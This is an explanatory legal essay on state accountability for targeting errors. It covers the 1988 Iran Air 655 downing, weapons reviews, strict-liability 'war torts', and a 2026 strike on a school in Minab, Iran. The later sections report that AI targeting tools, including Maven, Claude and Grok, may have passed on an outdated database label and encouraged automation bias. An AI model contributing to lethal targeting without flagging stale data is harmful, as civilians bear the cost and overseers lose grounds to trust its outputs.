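The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the official inquiry found that they had misinterpreted the system's data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing. The plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but they believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched while it was nine miles away, and all 290 people on board died.

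Crootof writes that Aegis itself mislabelled the airliner, but the inquiry found that people had misread correct data. Which account is right affects who was at fault aboard the ship, but the United States was responsible either way because the captain, the crew and the combat system all belonged to the US Navy.

The inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, denied that negligence had caused the mistakes. The same newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* adds that they assigned Iran heavy responsibility and planned no discipline. In his memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances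 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Carlucci also asked that an administrative censure be withdrawn. He did announce psychological testing for the system's operators and changes to its displays, which suggests that the Pentagon thought it could make such errors less likely.

Families of some victims sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because American law bars claims that arise from combat.

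According to the International Court of Justice's overview, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran applied to the court on 17 May 1989, and its claims included violations of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The United States objected to the court's jurisdiction in March 1991. In its reply, Iran noted that the United States accepted that the treaties in principle let the court decide such disputes, but claimed that Iran had not met certain preconditions. The two governments were therefore still disputing whether the court could hear the case, and the judges never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful.

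In February 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranians killed. The published record of the *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* confirms that the court then removed the case from its list. Crootof stresses that the United States never admitted fault. Within days of the attack it had offered to compensate the families, so it apparently objected mainly to accepting blame, not to paying.

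If the case had continued, the United States could have argued that its mistake was honest and reasonable. It was probably honest, and the crew's great stress and the few minutes they had to decide support the claim that it was reasonable. But the ship had accurate data available, and the scheduled airliner was flying where such flights normally fly. The better view is that a careful crew would have noticed that the plane was climbing, though judges might have disagreed.

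After more than seven years, the families received part of what the law calls reparation. But no ruling established how carefully a crew must check its reading of a computer before firing. Such a ruling would have been the most relevant precedent for today's weapons.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

A state can prevent some of these disputes by checking a weapon before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For the munitions in the ambulance case, reviewers would have to ask where the 5 percent error rate came from, whether it held for ambulances, and what limits on place and time would make the weapon lawful. They might approve the weapon for open country but forbid its use on roads with civilian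 traffic.

A good review also makes later excuses harder, because it records what the state knew. If an officer ignored limits the reviewers set, the state would still be responsible for the officer's actions and could hardly call the result reasonable. If the state had skipped the review, it would have trouble showing that it took care. A lax review makes excuses easier, because it gives the state a written finding that the weapon is lawful.

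States have considerable freedom to review weapons laxly. Each reviews its own, and Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their reviews. Non-members of the treaty, such as the United States, review weapons under their own policies. It is also debatable whether a program that only ranks targets is a means or method of warfare, and when a software update turns an approved weapon into a new one. An update can change the behaviour of thousands of drones overnight, but the final CCW text omits reviews of modified weapons.

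Nayak and colleagues found that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. They propose that each review panel include at least one independent AI expert and one specialist in humanitarian law. States would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready. The same procedure could work for drones. Governments would worry about revealing weaknesses to an enemy, but the ICRC is used to keeping secrets. A confidential deposit would at least stop a state from rewriting its review after an accident.

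Nayak and colleagues also draft a rule under which a state would be responsible for harm by an autonomous cyber weapon even if no person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by proving that the weapon had met a high standard of human control and had acted outside its programmed limits. Placing the burden of proof on the state is sensible, because the state has the evidence. The exception is riskier, because it would excuse the state when its weapon behaved unpredictably, and unpredictability is one of the main reasons to regulate such weapons.

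### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof proposes a more radical solution, modeled on domestic tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. She defines a "war tort" as a serious violation of humanitarian law that makes a state responsible. For autonomous weapons she recommends strict liability, meaning the state pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

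One of her reasons is that victims can almost never show which engineer or officer was careless, or that the carelessness caused a particular death. Many legal systems already use strict liability for defective products and for dangerous but useful activities, where similar problems arise.

She also expects strict liability to change how often states use these weapons. Suppose each drone patrol over a town is worth $20,000 to an army but causes an average of $30,000 in civilian losses, however careful the army is. If the army has to pay only for harm caused by carelessness, a careful army pays nothing and keeps flying the patrols. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm, so it loses $10,000 per patrol and has a reason to stop or to patrol empty countryside instead.

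A later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), extends the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks. Under current law, a state that kills civilians in a lawful attack owes their families nothing, but the extended scheme would require it to pay.

A 1972 convention already imposes this kind of strict liability on states that launch space objects. They must pay for any damage the objects cause on the ground, even if no one proves they were at fault. Mauri models his "killer pays" rule on this convention, and the rule would cover errors no one could have prevented. But when a Soviet satellite came down over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and did not expressly acknowledge liability.

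Critics can object to the cost of compensation, though a rich country could afford it. At the rate of the 1996 settlement, compensation for 1,000 civilian deaths would be about $250 million, less than 4 percent of planned British spending on autonomous systems up to 2030. A poor country defending itself against invasion might not be able to pay, and it may be fighting on its own territory, among its own civilians. Crootof points out that states already make voluntary payments. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But a government can stop these payments at any time, and they set no standard for the next case.

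Strict liability could also create bad incentives. If it applied only to autonomous weapons, an army that killed ten civilians with carefully aimed artillery would pay nothing, while one that killed five with autonomous drones would pay for all five. Armies would then have a financial reason to use the deadlier weapon. Crootof's broader version avoids this problem, but an enemy could raise the cost of every attack by placing its troops among civilians. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that liability without fault is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict.

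Armies also don't weigh costs as companies do. Taxpayers would fund the compensation, and a bill that arrives years later will not deter a commander who thinks a target is vital. A wealthy state might even treat compensation as a fee for permission to kill. Mauri answers that compensation without fault should cover only unavoidable errors, and that ordinary responsibility for carelessness should remain. This is persuasive if someone investigates whether the error was avoidable. A government that could avoid that inquiry by paying quickly would be buying silence, as happened in 1996.

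Haim Abraham objects to the principle behind the broad version of war torts. He thinks it blurs the difference between wrongs and the harms that the law of war permits, and that a state should owe reparation only for breaking that law. The reply is that a family's loss is the same either way, and that the state that chose the attack is better able to bear it. One can accept this without calling a lawful attack a wrong, for instance by treating compensation as a cost of waging war.

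Even under strict liability, a family would have to show whose drone it was, and a state that acts through proxies or hides its records could contest that.

The hardest obstacle is getting states to consent to a court's jurisdiction. Crootof suggests a specialised tribunal, which states might accept more readily than the International Court of Justice because it would not expose them to other kinds of lawsuit. Independent officials could bring cases for victims whose own governments will not. But Mauri concedes that the first states to develop and use these weapons might not join the treaty creating it. A country could instead pass a law letting its own courts hear claims against any state. Crootof considers this possible but much less desirable, since the accused state would probably claim immunity and the lawsuit could turn into a diplomatic conflict.

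## The Minab school strike of 2026 as a test of accountability

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American military was using AI to help find targets, and many commentators suspected that software had chosen the school, but nobody has confirmed this. People reportedly approved the target and officers reportedly set the coordinates, so Minab is not a confirmed case of force without human control. It is still a good test of accountability because the United States has the records, investigators and courts it would need to establish who was at fault.

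### The school and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school was inside the base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that, in the same period, the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and the school gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

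Missiles struck the compound three times between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., with at least 170 pupils present. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and asked their parents by phone to collect them. The second missile hit that room.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and weapons experts thought fragments from the school matched a Tomahawk. No country in the war other than the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

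Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, although the victim categories it lists add up to 155. It also cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In March, Tehran put the number at more than 175 (Reuters, 2026), and in May Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put it at about 180. The lower counts are probably more reliable because they come with a breakdown of the victims, but there is no final count.

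### An old label in a database

The error apparently began at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose database of potential targets still labelled the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to create coordinates without checking it against recent images.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency should have provided a safeguard. When the DIA's data are out of date, officers are supposed to consult the agency's satellite images, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). Investigators have also been examining this agency's role.

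*Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026) summarises a June Bloomberg report that an American intelligence analyst had noticed the change years earlier. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official targeting database, so the information never reached commanders. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) lists three causes from that account: outdated intelligence, late updating of satellite images, and excessive trust in AI. Both summaries are second-hand accounts from Russian media, so they may have lost important qualifications.

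*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes a more damaging account that a former DIA analyst gave in a Sky documentary. He said that analysts routinely warned senior staff about records nobody had reviewed for years, and that leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. Internal rules reportedly required a new review of each developed target every three to five years. Since the wall was up by 2016, a review should have happened at least once before the strike, and at least three times on a three-year schedule. But the analyst said the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of its hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, so the rule may never have applied to this building.

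### The pace of the campaign and the role of Maven

Völkerrechtsblog reports that the attackers struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days. Woodcock and Dorsey give about 5,000 for the same period and say that xAI's language model Grok generated 2,000 of them. The sources may be counting different things. The lower figure works out to a target about every three minutes, and the higher one to a target about every 70 seconds.

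These rates count attacks, not reviews, and the school was a fixed building that the Americans hit on a day they had chosen. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image, 25 analysts could check 2,000 targets in a 40-hour week, and 63 could check 5,000. Speed is therefore a poor excuse if the school had been on the target list for a week, but a better one if software added it a few hours before the attack.

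Reports differ on how much the Maven Smart System, the military's AI targeting platform, contributed to the error. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Officials told the newspaper that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Bloomberg's September account gives the technology a larger role, referring to excessive trust in AI.

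The two accounts can both be true. People made the labeling error, but officers may have questioned the label less because it appeared in a modern system beside thousands of correct entries. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old label without any check, it may have made the error look like sound analysis. Trusting the label for that reason would be a form of automation bias.

*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) adds that such platforms let planners choose their data sources and can flag old data. If Maven was involved, it therefore matters whether it showed a warning, and whether someone had switched the warning off or saw it and carried on. According to RSN's *Pentagon*, 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and whether a person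 had verified the result.

### Cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon once had a programme for preventing this kind of mistake. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the department adopted a civilian harm reduction plan in August 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions under Pete Hegseth. In May 2026 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the department had systematically failed to implement the plan, according to *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (ScheerPost, 2026).

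The cuts could plausibly have contributed to the strike, but nobody has shown that they did. The outdated label predates Hegseth's tenure and remained in place during the years when the programme was running. To connect the cuts to the strike, investigators would have to show that a particular post or procedure would have caught the error in the months before the attack. American targeting doctrine, as Just Security describes it, already required officers to confirm a target's current status, whether or not a civilian-harm specialist was present.

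### Official statements and the UN inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), citing two officials, reported that by 11 March American investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school.

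On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the full investigation was "coming to an end". Shalev reports that he also conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers complained in July that investigators had reportedly submitted their work in April and that Congress still had not seen it (Egypt Independent, 2026). Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

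In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a harsher conclusion than the Pentagon reportedly reached. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and had not been hit by a stray missile or damaged by the attack on the base. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

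The White House dismissed the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The same UN report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, but those crimes would not excuse crimes by another state. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had left the Human Rights Council, which created the mission. Neither office disputed the evidence about the school in its response.

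By mid-September the administration had not directly accepted responsibility or released the Pentagon's findings, and it is unclear whether that changed by December. Press TV's *‘We will never forget’* (2026) reported that Iran's president was still blaming both the United States and Israel on 27 November, although the evidence about the missile points only to the United States.

### Error, violation or war crime

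One could argue that the error was excusable because the officers honestly believed they were attacking a naval building. American doctrine allows an attack when the attacker reasonably believes, in good faith, that the target is lawful. An officer might argue that it was reasonable to trust the official database. Military lawyers who saw the same label in the database would have had no reason to object either.

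This excuse is much weaker for the United States than for any one officer. The law of state responsibility combines what different officials knew, and at least one analyst reportedly knew that the building was a school. Journalists also recognised it from public sources. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Rona, in *The Iranian School Strike*, thinks the attack almost certainly broke the duty of precaution, which the United States accepts as customary law although it has not joined the relevant treaty. That view is the most convincing on the public evidence, because a satellite image of the fixed building was available and no emergency required the Americans to attack before looking at the image.

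Lawyers disagree more about distinction, the duty to attack only military objectives. Just Security describes an attack on a civilian building as a violation on its face, even if a reasonable belief that the building was a military objective might excuse it. Rona doubts that an honest mistake breaches this duty at all.

Whether anyone committed a war crime is harder still, because that requires a guilty mental element. Three positions have emerged:

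- Just Security considers a war crime unlikely under the ICC Statute, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a working school.
- Bo treats gross failures to take precautions, though not war crimes in themselves, as evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure in Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the people involved did not at least accept the risk of an unlawful attack.
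- The UN mission relied on the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The label seems odd for precise missiles that hit the intended building, and Rona notes that lawyers normally use it for attackers who don't care what they strike. But an army that fires precisely at an address without finding out what is there could fit that description.

Bo's inference depends on what the officers looked at. Anyone who opened a recent image would have seen from the coloured walls that it showed a school, but this does not prove that anyone opened one. A charge of recklessness would be plausible if an officer knew the entry was years old and skipped the check to save time, but much weaker if the screen gave no date. The UN mission also needed only reasonable grounds for its findings, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

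If officers learned what the first missile had hit and still let the second and third go ahead, they could no longer claim to be mistaken about the target. If they had programmed all three in advance with no pause to reassess, that raises a separate problem under the duty of constant care, according to Just Security.

Prosecutors could try two other charges under American law. The War Crimes Act covers certain breaches of a 1907 treaty that requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that these buildings include schools and that failing to take precautions is a crime under the Act. The treaty does not list schools, so a defence lawyer would contest his reading. Dereliction of duty under military law is a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would only have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should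 have known of it, and culpably neglected it.

### Possible bearers of responsibility

It is unclear whether the military has disciplined or charged anyone over Minab, or paid any of the families. Armies often handle discipline in private, and the unpublished inquiry may contain recommendations. The public record is still enough for a rough assessment of each party that might be held responsible.

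The analyst who noted the change seems to have done the job properly. The analysts or managers who should have updated the official record are better candidates for blame, but a court-martial could try them for dereliction of duty only if they were uniformed personnel. If they were civilians, their employer could dismiss them. Whoever left the analyst's tool unconnected to the target database may bear more responsibility than any analyst.

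The officers who set the coordinates, the lawyers who reviewed them and the commander who approved the target shared the duty to verify it. They are the people most likely to face a case for dereliction of duty. A war crimes case based on command responsibility would face a familiar obstacle, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate and there may not have been one.

Rona thinks people who set the policies behind the attack may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. Hegseth has denounced "stupid rules of engagement" and praised "maximum lethality" over "tepid legality". These statements could become evidence if prosecutors showed that they led to a change in the rules and that the change led to this strike, which would be hard to prove. Trump's false accusation against Iran came after the deaths, so it matters for the honesty of the investigation but not for the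 attack itself.

The software suppliers are Palantir, which makes the Maven platform, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amnesty International USA criticised Anthropic's chief executive, who told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, and pointed to the human making the final decision. If he didn't know, the company sold a product for a use it could not monitor. That may justify criticism, but it doesn't prove that the product failed. Crootof points out that military contractors are also largely shielded from product liability, so the families would have little chance of compensation from either company even if a defect had contributed to the strike.

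The strongest claim is that the United States is responsible as a state, since the officers, agencies and missiles were all American. The UN mission called for reparations, but its report is not binding. The International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear a case, and the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

Rona considers accountability of any kind unlikely for now and sees no prospect of a criminal investigation under Trump. He notes, however, that the War Crimes Act permits the death penalty when a war crime kills someone, which removes any time limit on prosecution, so a future administration could bring charges. Some foreign courts can also try war crimes wherever they occur, which could put suspects at risk when they travel.

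### Did speed or neglect leave nobody answerable?

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI changed the conditions in which people made decisions by moving old data into attacks faster, leaving less time to question it, and hiding where it came from. In their view, each person handled a small part of a process that nobody fully understood, so investigators may struggle to name a culprit. They claim only that legal responsibility becomes harder to attribute, not that it disappears. They also fear that a faster pace will gradually change what counts as a reasonable mistake.

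Crootof blames the Pentagon as an institution, arguing that it knew how to reduce such errors and chose not to. Two older mistakes, both made without language models, support her argument. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and the government called it a "tragic incident".

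The known facts about the database favour Crootof's argument. The label was wrong for about ten years, so the error was not a problem of speed. Responsibility was already divided before any AI system processed the entry, because one analyst knew the truth, a separate tool stored it, and commanders relied on something else. Leaders could also have afforded better maintenance. If each of 200,000 entries needed one day of work every five years, about 180 full-time analysts could keep them current, only slightly more than the number of people the Pentagon had hired for civilian protection.

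Woodcock and Dorsey may still be right about the last days before the strike, because a slower process might have given an officer time to open a recent image before anyone acted on the old error. On Crootof's account, the law is lacking as well as political will. She accepts that only people who act wilfully should face criminal liability for war crimes, and argues that the law therefore provides no remedy for many preventable accidents.

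Evidence from the Pentagon's files could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | Speed spread responsibility | Political will is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When the school entered the strike list | Hours before the attack, among hundreds of targets | Weeks or months before |
| What the reviewers saw | A recommendation with no date for the data | A warning about old data, which someone ignored |
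| Who knew the database was unreliable | Only analysts far from the decision | Leaders who chose to accept it |
| Comparable targets reviewed without Maven | Fewer outdated entries got through | Just as many got through |
| Result of a full inquiry | No one had a clear duty and a fair chance to catch the error | Named people neglected clear duties, and nobody acted |

A finished inquiry should contain most of this, apart from the comparison with other targets. The Pentagon could publish the dates, the decisions and the warnings on the screen while withholding the names of junior staff and the technical details of its sensors. Its refusal to publish even that much prevents outsiders from finding out whether the file identifies culpable people, though it does not prove that the file does. People made the decision to refuse months after the pressure of the first day had passed.
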